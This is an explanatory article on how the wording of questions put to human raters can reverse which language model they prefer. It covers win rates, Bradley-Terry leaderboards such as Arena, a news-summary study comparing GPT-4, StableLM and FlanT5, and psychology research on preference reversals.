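# How the question put to raters can reverse which language model they prefer

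## How human preferences become a ranking of models

Human preference evaluation compares language models, the AI systems that write text in answer to a prompt, by asking raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers) which model's output they like better. It suits tasks that have no answer key. For example, two summaries of the same news article can both be accurate but differ in length, emphasis and readability, so somebody has to judge which is better. The raters' answers are added up over many inputs to rank the models.

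A ranking of models depends on the question put to raters as well as on the models themselves. Raters who favour one model's output overall may favour the other's when the question names a particular quality. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues found this with summaries of news articles in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024). The way an evaluator turns single judgements into a ranking helps explain how this can happen.

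### From single judgements to win rates

The evaluator chooses a set of inputs, such as articles to summarise or questions to answer, and every model produces an output for each. A rater then sees the outputs for one input side by side, usually without the models' names, and says which is better. A judgement between two outputs for the same input is called a pairwise comparison. Raters can also rank several outputs, which yields more comparisons for the same amount of reading. Ranking three outputs gives three pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

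Researchers usually report these judgements as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's output to the other's. Suppose models A, B and C each summarise the same ten articles, and one rater ranks the three summaries of each article by preference.

| Order, best first | Number of articles |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 |
| A, C, B | 3 |
| B, A, C | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 |

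The rater ranked A above B for seven of the ten articles, so A's win rate against B is 70%. A's win rate against C is 80%, and B's win rate against C is 60%. A beats both other models and B beats C, so the ranking is A, B, C, although the rater gave exactly that order for only three articles.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Counting wins is enough to rank models when every model has answered every input, but this is rare on public leaderboards. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the website of the same name, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs. Raters compare some pairs often and others rarely, and each comparison has its own prompt.

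To put all the models on one scale, Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for results of paired contests. It gives each model *i* a score *s* and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* to a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as the gap widens. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. With C fixed at 0, the fitted scores for the ten articles above are about 0.44 for B and 1.33 for A. These scores predict win rates of 71% for A over B, 79% for A over C and 61% for B over C. The predictions are close to the observed 70%, 80% and 60% but don't match them exactly, because only two free scores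 are fitted to three win rates.

To handle ties, Arena counts each win as two matches with the same result and each tie as one match won and one lost, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Arena then rescales the scores to resemble chess Elo ratings, so a model with a 400-point lead has odds of about ten to one of beating the other.

The formula makes the strong assumption that each model has a single score, so the chance that A beats B does not depend on who is voting or what that person wants. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, object that people come to language models with different goals, some wanting concise answers and others thorough ones, so a single number may describe nobody's preferences well. In one of their examples, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them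 in exactly the opposite order. The Bradley-Terry ranking puts a first and f last, even though f is the favourite of 40% of users.

A single score also rules out cycles. If A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then A must beat C. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of methods for learning from preferences, notes that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different attribute decides each comparison. The fitting procedure will still return three scores for such data. It will also return scores for votes pooled from raters who were answering different questions, and the resulting table would not show that the questions differed.

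### What people use the rankings for

The simplest use of human preferences is to choose a model. A company that wants summaries of its own documents can run a few candidates on a sample and ask some readers which they prefer. Shaib and colleagues, who had such a company in mind, concluded that about 50 inputs were enough to tell which of two summarisation models people preferred, but not to determine the size of the preference.

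A visitor to Arena, a public leaderboard, types any prompt, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Arena gives voters no purpose or criterion for judging, so their votes are overall preferences, meaning judgements of which output is better overall. Chiang and colleagues explain that a consistent rubric is hard to set across so many people, whereas anyone can say which of two answers is better. Under Arena's policy for listing models, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the table. Arena also sells detailed analyses of its users' preferences to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that this service had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue by June 2026.

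Developers also use this kind of judgement to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect comparisons of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher on the reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training sequence, where it mostly influences style and preferences that are hard to specify. The reward model commonly uses the Bradley-Terry formula too, here with a score for each output. The question put to raters during training can therefore affect what a model later writes, as well as where it ranks.

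### What can change while the models stay the same

Two evaluations of the same pair of models can differ in several ways, including their task framing, which is what the instruction tells raters about purpose or criterion. The instruction may state a purpose, such as choosing the summary for a lawyer preparing a case, or for a child. It may instead ask a criterion question, which is about a single quality, such as "Which answer is easier to follow?" Evaluators do change the task framing, sometimes within one project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early InstructGPT models, reports that helpfulness to the user took priority when labelers compared outputs for training. For the final evaluations, the researchers asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A helpful answer to a dangerous request could therefore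 do well under the training instruction and badly under the later one.

The response format also varies. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine outputs at a time for training, and in evaluation they also rated single outputs from 1 to 7. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Lambert adds that the effect of small interface changes on people's behaviour is not well studied.

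The format matters partly because some formats mix two kinds of judgement. On Arena, a vote for the left or right answer is a relative judgement, while a vote for "both are bad" is an absolute one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) separates the two in 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Raters had become harder to please but still preferred the same models. An evaluator who tracked only the rate of acceptable answers would have wrongly concluded that the models had got worse.

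Raters may also differ in how much they know about what they are judging. Arena's voters wrote the prompt and know what they wanted from it. The InstructGPT labelers mostly judged answers to other people's prompts and had to infer from the text what the writer wanted, as the paper acknowledges. Knowing the models' names also matters, and Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official ranking.

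Finally, the ranking depends on the mix of inputs. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, let each model's Bradley-Terry score vary with prompt length and fitted the scores to Arena votes. The estimated order of five models changed as prompts grew longer, although for long prompts the data could no longer separate several of them. Rankings can also change with language. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models and found that Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last in votes from Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of their language groups may be small (their comparison of rankings allows groups with as few as 50 votes), so part of such a drop could be chance. A change of language also changes both the raters and the prompts.

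### Reversals, shifts and noise

A reversal happens when changing the question, but not the outputs, changes which of two models raters prefer. In the example with ten articles, A beat B by seven to three on overall preference. Suppose the rater looks at the same twenty summaries again, answers a criterion question, and chooses A for only four articles. A's win rate has fallen below 50%, so B is now the preferred model. If A's win rate had instead risen to 90%, or fallen to 55% in a larger sample, A would still be ahead. Such a change is called a shift, because the preference changes in size but not in direction. A shift can matter to a buyer weighing quality against price, but it doesn't change which model ranks higher.

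Noise is the variation that would appear even if the evaluator asked the same question again, because different inputs, different raters, or the same rater on another day would give somewhat different results. Raters often disagree, and the InstructGPT paper reports that its training labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Noise matters more in small samples. If raters had no preference between A and B and made ten choices at random, a split of seven to three or wider would still occur about a third of the time. The apparent reversal in the example could also be noise. It could come from a rater who changed three choices from A to B, and if the direction of each change were random, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

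Large samples reduce this problem but don't remove it when models are close. In the Arena table for the week to 6 September 2026, which IT之家 published in its *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the top two models had 1507 and 1505 points, with margins of error of 5 and 4. A two-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 50.3%. Huang and colleagues searched an older set of Arena votes for the few whose removal would most affect the ranking, and found that removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first. Losing the same share of votes at random would not necessarily have that effect, but the result does mean that when two models are nearly level, a different winner under a different question is weak evidence of a reversal. The evidence is much stronger when a model's win rate is well above 50% under one question and well below it under the other.

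The outputs have to stay fixed because otherwise a change of winner has two possible causes. Suppose an evaluator wants summaries for busy readers and adds that purpose to both the raters' instruction and the models' prompt. B, which used to lose, now wins. The raters may value brevity more than they did, or B may be better at writing short summaries when told to and would have won under the old question too. The evaluator can't tell which from the new win rate. Running the models again with the old prompt isn't safe either, since a language model can write a different text each time. The evaluator has to save one set of outputs and ask raters both questions about it. By this standard, the changes of order that came with longer prompts or other languages are not reversals, however large they are, because different prompts produce different outputs.

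## An experiment with four questions about the same news summaries

Shaib and colleagues had raters compare the same set of news summaries, written by three models, under four different instructions. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, raters preferred GPT-4's summary to StableLM's about four times out of five overall. When asked which summary best captured the main details, they preferred StableLM's more than two times out of three. That reversal is far too large to be noise. The study also reports a reversal between StableLM and FlanT5, but that one could easily be chance.

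### The summaries, the raters and the questions

The models were FlanT5-XXL and StableLM, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-4. Newer models now outperform all three. The researchers gave each model the article and a short request for a summary. The FlanT5 prompt asked for one paragraph, while the other two set no length. None of the prompts mentioned a purpose such as monitoring the news, so the models could not adapt their summaries to the questions raters would later answer.

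The researchers took 100 articles from each of three standard collections of English news: CNN/Daily Mail, XSUM and Newsroom. They considered 100 enough because automatic scores had already separated FlanT5 from StableLM after 25 to 50 articles. They then hired seven professional proofreaders through Upwork, a freelancing website. Three judged the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, three judged Newsroom and one judged XSUM. Each earned a flat $325 for 100 articles. The work took each rater 10 to 13 hours, or six to eight minutes per article to read three summaries, rank them, read the article and check the summaries for errors.

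The four instructions were:

1. Rank the summaries in order of preference.
2. Rank them in order of preference, assuming that you are monitoring the news for important world events.
3. "Which summary best captures the main details of the event being reported on?"
4. "Which summary contains the fewest unnecessary details?"

Under the first instruction, raters give an overall preference. The world-events instruction adds a purpose, but raters decide what serves it. The last two are criterion questions.

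### The win rates and the rankings they produce

These are the win rates for the 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, with the order of the three models that follows from them.

| Question | StableLM over FlanT5 | StableLM over GPT-4 | FlanT5 over GPT-4 | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 54% | 21% | 21% | GPT-4, StableLM, FlanT5 |
| Important world events | 47% | 20% | 27% | GPT-4, FlanT5, StableLM |
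| Main details | 76% | 69% | 27% | StableLM, GPT-4, FlanT5 |
| Fewest unnecessary details | 42% | 5% | 30% | GPT-4, FlanT5, StableLM |

StableLM's rank changes the most from question to question. It comes second on the overall question, first on main details and last on the other two. GPT-4 ranks first on every question except main details, and raters preferred it to FlanT5 on all four.

Shaib and colleagues count reversals in two of the three pairs. StableLM led FlanT5 overall with 54% but fell to 47% when raters imagined monitoring world events. Against GPT-4, StableLM won only 21% overall but had a clear lead on main details. The paper's text gives its win rate on main details as 76%, both in the February 2024 preprint and in the version published that June, while the figure shows 69%. The 76% is almost certainly a slip, because it is StableLM's win rate against FlanT5 on the same question,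 shown in the next panel of the figure. StableLM is well ahead on either number, and the calculations below use 69%.

The paper reports that preferences also varied with the question for XSUM and Newsroom, but it does not point out a reversal in either collection. The overall win rates were mostly lopsided, with the preferred model winning 79%, 90% and 68% of comparisons in the three XSUM pairs and 58%, 79% and 79% in the three Newsroom pairs. The XSUM rates all come from one proofreader, so any change between questions in that collection could reflect how that person read the instructions.

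### Is either reversal larger than noise?

A win rate from 100 articles is an estimate of the rate that the same raters would give over a much larger supply of similar articles. Its standard error is the typical size of the gap between the two, and for rates near 50% it is about five percentage points. When two win rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ come from separate sets of *n* articles, the standard error of the difference between them is

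$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

StableLM's fall from 54% to 47% against FlanT5 is 7 points, or about one standard error (7.1 points). The rise from 21% to 69% against GPT-4 is 48 points, or nearly eight standard errors (6.2 points each). According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), chance alone produces a difference of more than one standard error 32% of the time, and a difference of more than five standard errors less than once in a million times. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors, which chance exceeds 5% of the time.

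For a reversal, the two win rates also have to be clearly on opposite sides of 50%. If raters had no preference, 100 choices would give a rate within five points of 50%, or one standard error, about two times in three. StableLM's win rate against GPT-4 passes this test, since it is almost six standard errors below 50% overall, at 21%, and nearly four above on main details. For StableLM and FlanT5, the two rates are 54% and 47%, both within one standard error of 50%. If raters liked two models equally under both questions, the win rates would still fall on opposite sides of 50% nearly half the time.

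The table shows another change of winner for that pair. StableLM's rate against FlanT5 is 42% on fewest unnecessary details, which is 1.7 standard errors below its overall rate of 54%. Its rate on main details is 76%, and the two rates are more than five standard errors apart, so the choice between these criterion questions clearly affects how StableLM fares against FlanT5. It is less certain that raters would prefer FlanT5 on fewest unnecessary details, because 42% is only 1.6 standard errors below 50%.

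### What pairing changes

The formula above treats the two questions as if raters had answered them about different articles. In fact they judged the same summaries each time, so a better test looks at each article and asks whether the choice changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach for comparing two models on the same test questions. Articles differ in ways that affect both results, and taking the difference article by article removes that shared variation. The same reasoning applies to one pair of models judged under two questions. If the choice changed on *m* of *n* articles, the standard error of the difference becomes

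$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{m/n - (p_2 - p_1)^2}{n}}$$

Shaib and colleagues do not report *m*, the number of changed choices, but the win rates limit it. Suppose for simplicity that there is one choice per article. StableLM beat GPT-4 on 21 articles for the overall question and on 69 for main details, so at least 48 choices must have changed. At most 90 could have, if all 21 of StableLM's original wins went to GPT-4 and 69 of GPT-4's went to StableLM. For StableLM and FlanT5, *m* is between 7 and 99. These limits give a range for the result of a paired test.

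| Change in StableLM's win rate | Unpaired | Paired, most choices changed | Paired, fewest choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against FlanT5, 54% to 47% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Against GPT-4, 21% to 69% | 7.8 | 5.9 | 9.6 |

*Size of the change in standard errors.*

The reversal between StableLM and GPT-4 holds whatever the individual choices were. A paired analysis could make the change between StableLM and FlanT5 statistically significant, but only if raters changed very few answers. An exact test would reach the 5% threshold if no more than nine choices out of 100 had changed, with at least eight of them going to FlanT5. Raters would have to be very consistent to change so few answers about two models they like almost equally. Even then, the result would show that the instruction moved some choices towards FlanT5, but not which of the two models raters prefer under either instruction.

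### What three raters per article change

Each CNN/Daily Mail article had three raters, so every win rate is based on up to 300 judgements. If all 300 were independent, the standard errors would shrink by a factor of about 1.7. The change from 54% to 47% would then be 1.7 standard errors instead of 1.0, still short of 1.96.

The real gain is smaller, because three judgements of the same summaries tend to resemble each other. Miller treats such groups as clusters. Three judgements in a cluster count as three if they are unrelated, but as only one if they are identical. With three judgements per article and a correlation of *ρ* between them, 300 judgements count as about 300/(1 + 2*ρ*) independent ones, or 150 if *ρ* is 0.5.

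There are also only three raters, however many judgements each one makes. If one of them prefers long summaries, that preference affects all 100 articles, and adding articles will not average it out. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) shows how large this effect can be. Steen and Markert collected coherence and repetitiveness scores for news summaries from 60 raters per task and fitted a statistical model that allowed each rater to favour different systems. They then used the model to simulate studies in which all the systems were equally good. With 100 documents and the same three raters judging everything, standard significance tests found a difference in about 40% of the simulated studies, although the nominal error rate was 5%.

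Their simulation concerns which system is better under one question, so the 40% does not carry over directly to a change between questions. If a proofreader favours GPT-4 under both instructions, that bias mostly cancels when the evaluator compares the two, but a proofreader's personal reading of "main details" does not cancel. The nearly eight standard errors therefore support a claim about how these three proofreaders would judge more articles of the same kind, while any claim about readers in general rests on a sample of three people.

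One eccentric rater could not have produced the reversal alone, though. If the 69% is an average over the three raters, and one of them chose StableLM for every article, the other two must still have chosen it 53.5% of the time on average. If it comes from a majority vote, two raters had to agree on each of StableLM's wins. The paper calls the rates "aggregated" without explaining how. The method affects the size of the rates because majority voting exaggerates preferences. If three independent raters each prefer a model 70% of the time, it will win a majority on 78% of articles.

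### What the raters saw

For each article, raters ranked the three summaries on one page, then saw the article on a second page, where they marked factual errors. They therefore decided which summary best captured the main details without having read the source. They could see how much a summary contained, but could not directly tell whether it had left out the most important point.

This probably helped long summaries, and StableLM wrote the longest. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports average summary lengths for the same three models on 500 articles from each of two of the collections. On CNN/Daily Mail, StableLM averaged 133 words, FlanT5 64 and GPT-4 55. On XSUM, StableLM averaged 109, FlanT5 21 and GPT-4 62. The proofreaders may have read different summaries, but the gaps are wide enough for these averages to be a fair guide.

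In one example from the interface, raters chose between summaries of an article about Clever Hippo, a search tool for Facebook apps. One summary describes the tool as new and pretty useful in a single 14-word sentence. Another explains in about 60 words how users can refine a search. The longest, at about 114 words, adds the sorting menu and a list of popular searches, then repeats that the tool is useful. A reader without the article would naturally pick the longest summary when asked about main details, but could reject it when asked about unnecessary ones.

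The CNN/Daily Mail win rates broadly follow this pattern. StableLM beat both other models on main details and lost to both on fewest unnecessary details. But length can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4's summaries were slightly shorter than FlanT5's on average, yet GPT-4 won 73% of their comparisons on main details. Against StableLM, whose summaries were more than twice as long as FlanT5's, FlanT5 won only 58% of comparisons on fewest unnecessary details, while GPT-4 won 95%.

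The order of the questions may also have influenced the answers. The paper does not mention randomising it, or randomising the positions of the summaries on the screen. A rater who has just ranked three summaries overall may repeat that ranking to save effort, which would hide differences between questions. Raters who receive several questions about the same texts may also infer that the researcher expects different answers, which would exaggerate those differences. Questions about formatting, grammar and odd symbols appeared directly above the ranking task. This could have made proofreaders, who correct such faults for a living, give them more weight than an ordinary reader would.

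Raters probably ranked the summaries under every question, although the wording leaves this unclear. Two of the instructions tell raters to rank the summaries, whereas the criterion questions ask "which summary", as if one choice were enough. If the response format changed along with the criterion, it could partly explain the reversal. The win rates are evidence against such a change. Suppose raters had named only one summary for main details, and the researchers had calculated each pair's win rate from the articles where raters chose one of the two. StableLM's odds against FlanT5 were 76 to 24 and GPT-4's were 73 to 27, so StableLM would have beaten GPT-4 about 54% of the time, well below the 69% in the figure. Full rankings can produce all three rates.

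Agreement between the raters was low on the two questions for which the study reports it. Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| CNN/Daily Mail raters | Factual errors | Text quality problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.522 | 0.053 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.249 | 0.539 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.133 | −0.081 |

Raters 1 and 2 agreed moderately about factual errors and hardly at all about text quality, while raters 1 and 3 showed nearly the reverse. Shaib and colleagues expected much better agreement on facts. They suggest that some raters may have tolerated minor errors, such as vague wording, more than others did, or that raters found the checking mentally demanding. The study gives no kappa for the rankings, so we don't know how much the raters agreed on preferences. If they agreed poorly, small differences like the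 one between 54% and 47% are less trustworthy. Poor agreement can't explain the large reversal, because careless or random answers pull a win rate towards 50%, and StableLM's rate went past 50% to 69%.

### Are 50 articles enough?

To check their conclusion that about 50 articles are enough, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 25 and 1,000 of 50 from the 100 judged articles and recalculated the overall win rates for each. Some samples of 25 changed the winner, but the researchers report that no sample of 50 did, in any pair or collection.

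This procedure measures whether 50 articles give the same result as 100, but the result from 100 can itself be misleading. For example, StableLM's 54% against FlanT5 does not establish a preference, so a smaller sample that also puts StableLM ahead only reproduces an uncertain result.

The number of judgements an evaluator needs depends mainly on how lopsided the preference is. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the approximation

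$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

where *δ* is the distance between the true win rate and one half, and *n* is the number of independent judgements that give a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% threshold. Fifty judgements are enough when the true rate is about 73% or higher. A rate of 79% needs only 31 judgements, one of 58% needs about 410, and one of 54% more than 1,600. Taking the overall win rates in the study at face value, 50 articles with one judgement each would suffice for six of its nine pairs. The exceptions are StableLM and FlanT5 on CNN/Daily Mail, the 68% pair in XSUM and the 58% pair in Newsroom.

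Public votes show a similar mix of clear and close comparisons. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, Lee found a median margin of 32 points from an even split, which takes about 26 judgements to detect. But 17.6% of those pairs had margins of 10 points or less. Lee adds that pairs with a clear winner tend to collect more votes, so the median makes comparisons look easier than they usually are. Fifty articles are a reasonable number for choosing between two models of very different quality, such as GPT-4 and FlanT5 in 2024, but too few for choosing between close competitors.

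The resampling itself also has a problem. Random samples from 100 articles should have win rates that centre on the rate for all 100, and the average of 1,000 samples should be within about half a point of it. For XSUM and Newsroom, the averages are within a point of the full rates, which rounding could explain. For CNN/Daily Mail, this is true of only one of the three pairs. In one of GPT-4's two comparisons, GPT-4 won 79% on the full set, but the samples averaged 67% for 25 articles and 68% for 50. No sample of 50 exceeded 75%, so the full result is outside the range of the samples supposedly drawn from it.

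The numbers for StableLM and FlanT5 are stranger. StableLM's full win rate is 54%, while the samples of 25 average 60%. For samples of 50, the figure gives a maximum of 78%, a mean of 72% and a minimum of 78%, although a minimum can't be higher than a mean. If the true win rate for the 100 articles is 54%, FlanT5 should have come out ahead in roughly a quarter of the samples of 50, or about one in seven if the rates average three raters who answer independently, but the figure shows no such samples. The XSUM extremes also look odd, because one rater making 50 choices without ties can produce only even percentages, and the range for one pair runs from 69% to 91%.

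The full rates and the samples may combine the raters differently or come from different versions of the data, and the paper does not discuss the mismatch. Until someone explains it, the CNN/Daily Mail samples can't support the claim about 50 articles, and the overall win rates in the first row of the table are somewhat less certain.

The reversal between StableLM and GPT-4 holds despite that doubt. Even if the mismatch is in that pair's results and StableLM's true overall rate was 32% instead of 21%, the rise to 69% would still be 5.6 standard errors. The doubt matters more for StableLM and FlanT5. If StableLM's overall rate against FlanT5 was 60%, the fall to 47% would be nearly two standard errors, and if it was 72%, the fall would be almost four. The world-events instruction would then have had a real effect on raters' choices, but 47% would still be too close to 50% to show that they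 had come to prefer FlanT5.

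## Why a different question can reverse a ranking

The raters who preferred GPT-4's summaries overall but StableLM's for main details didn't necessarily contradict themselves. A summary has several qualities, and raters give more weight to one when they are asked about it. But psychologists have found that people can reverse a preference even when they are asked for the same thing in two different ways, so a reversal isn't always a sensible response to a new question.

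### Weighing the qualities of an output

Suppose a rater scores summaries from 0 to 1 on two qualities: coverage, meaning how much of the important content a summary includes, and brevity. The rater's value for a summary is a weighted sum,

$$V = w \times \text{coverage} + (1-w) \times \text{brevity}$$

where *w* is the share of the weight that goes to coverage. Asking which summary best captures the main details moves *w* towards 1, and asking which has the fewest unnecessary details moves it towards 0. An overall question leaves *w* to the rater. Here are two invented summaries of one article.

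| | Coverage | Brevity | Value if *w* = 0.5 | Value if *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long summary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Short summary | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The long summary is 0.2 ahead on coverage and 0.5 behind on brevity. It wins only if 0.2*w* is greater than 0.5(1 − *w*), so coverage must have more than about 71% of the weight. Even a rater who cares twice as much about coverage as about brevity prefers the short summary.

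Raters differ in their weights, and the long summary's win rate is the share of raters whose weight is above 71%. If raters answering an overall question have weights spread evenly between 40% and 80%, about 21% of them choose the long summary. If a question about main details raises every rater's weight by 20 points, 71% choose it. When two outputs have opposite strengths, a moderate change in what each rater cares about can change a large majority for one into a large majority for the other.

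If one output is better on every quality, no weights can reverse the preference. Its weighted sum is always higher, because no weight is negative and at least one is above zero. A weighted sum isn't always realistic, since a summary that accuses the wrong person of a crime may be worthless however complete it is. But an output that is better on every quality can't lose under any other rule either, as long as improving a quality never makes an output worse.

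This holds for single outputs, but a ranking compares models. Suppose model A's summaries are slightly shorter than B's for all ten articles in a test, while their coverage is 0.6 better for three articles and 0.1 worse for the other seven. A is better on average on both qualities, yet it wins all ten comparisons on brevity and only three on coverage. To rule out a reversal, an evaluator has to know that one model is better on both qualities for every article.

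An evaluator can nearly always find weights that fit a reversal after the fact, so the weighted sum explains little unless the evaluator also measures each quality separately. The four questions about news summaries allow one rough check. GPT-4 beat FlanT5 on both criterion questions. If only those two qualities mattered, GPT-4 should also have won on the other two questions, and it did.

### Pooling votes from different questions

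A leaderboard that mixes votes on several questions still has one winner, but the winner depends on the mix. StableLM's win rate against GPT-4 was 69% on main details and 5% on fewest unnecessary details. If a share *m* of the pooled votes is about main details and the rest are about unnecessary ones, StableLM's pooled win rate is

$$0.69m + 0.05(1-m)$$

StableLM wins more than 50% of comparisons only if *m*, the share of votes on main details, is above about 70%. With equal numbers of votes on the two questions, StableLM wins 37% of comparisons and GPT-4 looks clearly better. With 80% of the votes on main details, StableLM wins 56% and ranks first, although no rater has changed their opinion of any summary.

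The Bradley-Terry model can't represent both results, because the gap between two scores fixes a single win probability. StableLM's score would have to be 0.80 above GPT-4's to give a 69% win rate and 2.94 below it to give 5%. Fitting the model to an equal mix of votes from the two questions puts StableLM's score 0.53 below GPT-4's. This predicts a 37% win rate on both questions, which is 32 points off on each. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would narrow the margin of error around 37% but wouldn't move the estimate closer to 69% or 5%.

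If a third model, FlanT5, is added to the pool, with the same mix of questions and equal numbers of votes for every pair, the Bradley-Terry order follows each model's total wins. StableLM then needs about 74% of the votes to be on main details to rank first. Between 70% and 74%, it beats GPT-4 in direct comparisons but ranks below it.

One remedy is to let the scores depend on the question, as Avelar Menendez and colleagues let them depend on the prompt. In their analysis, each model's score is a straight-line function of features such as prompt length, and two models swap ranks where their lines cross. The weighted sum is also a straight-line function, in this case of *w*. As *w* rises from 0 to 1, the long summary's value rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the short one's falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and the lines cross at about *w* = 0.71. Fitting scores that depend on the question requires knowing which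 question each rater answered, but Arena's votes don't include that information.

### Different answers to what should be the same question

Economic theories of choice assume that equivalent ways of asking for a preference produce the same ranking, a principle called procedure invariance. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested it with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The 173 students first chose the bet they would rather play in each pair, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

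They chose the safer bet 51% of the time but put the higher price on it only 12% of the time. Of the students, 127 (73%) later priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little, so a large prize leads to a high price. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In the weighted sum, they therefore give the prize more weight when pricing bets than when choosing between them.

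Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether careless answers could produce this pattern. They supposed that students truly preferred the safer bet with the same probability *p* in both tasks, but made random errors at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Under these assumptions, the data give *p*(1 − *p*) a value of 0.295, but its maximum is 0.25, at *p* = 0.5. Even at that value of *p*, the two opposite kinds of reversal should be equally common, but students chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

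No money was at stake in that experiment. In a smaller one, 14 students played the bets for real winnings, and six of them reversed every time they had chosen a safer bet. Their answers could be very consistent within each procedure, choosing or pricing. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550.

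Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) recounts how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit preference reversals and instead reproduced them. Later researchers eliminated the reversals only in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A rater paid a flat fee, like the proofreaders who judged the news summaries, faces no such penalties.

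The form of the answer also matters outside gambling. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, proposed that the most important quality counts for more when people choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. Slovic describes one of their problems, in which 67% of people choosing between two road-safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. In related experiments, Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that rating scales gave results between those of choosing and matching.

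People also seem to give more weight to whatever resembles the answer they have to give. In another experiment that Slovic describes, researchers replaced the money prizes in some bets with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. Reversals between choices and prices fell from 41% to 24%, presumably because setting a price no longer drew people's attention to the size of the prize. Similarly, a question about "details" could lead raters to pay more attention to how many details a summary contains than to whether they are the right ones, which would favour long summaries.

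Raters may also judge an output differently when they see it alone. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language named KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9.

| Average salary offered | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
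|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The students knew what a good grade was but had little idea whether 10 or 70 programs was a lot. Seeing both candidates made the difference in experience obvious. The change between the two rows is nearly five standard errors, far more than chance would likely produce. The $2,000 lead in the top row is only 1.65 standard errors, so it is less certain that students who saw both candidates preferred the experienced one.

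A second experiment, reported in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), tests the explanation more directly. One CD player held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, while the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. Students who saw both would pay more for the player with less distortion, $228 against $204. Among students who saw only one, those shown the 20-disc player would pay more, $256 against $212. When other students were told that ratings ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%, the reversal disappeared, and they would pay about $40 more for the player with less distortion whether the players were shown together or separately.

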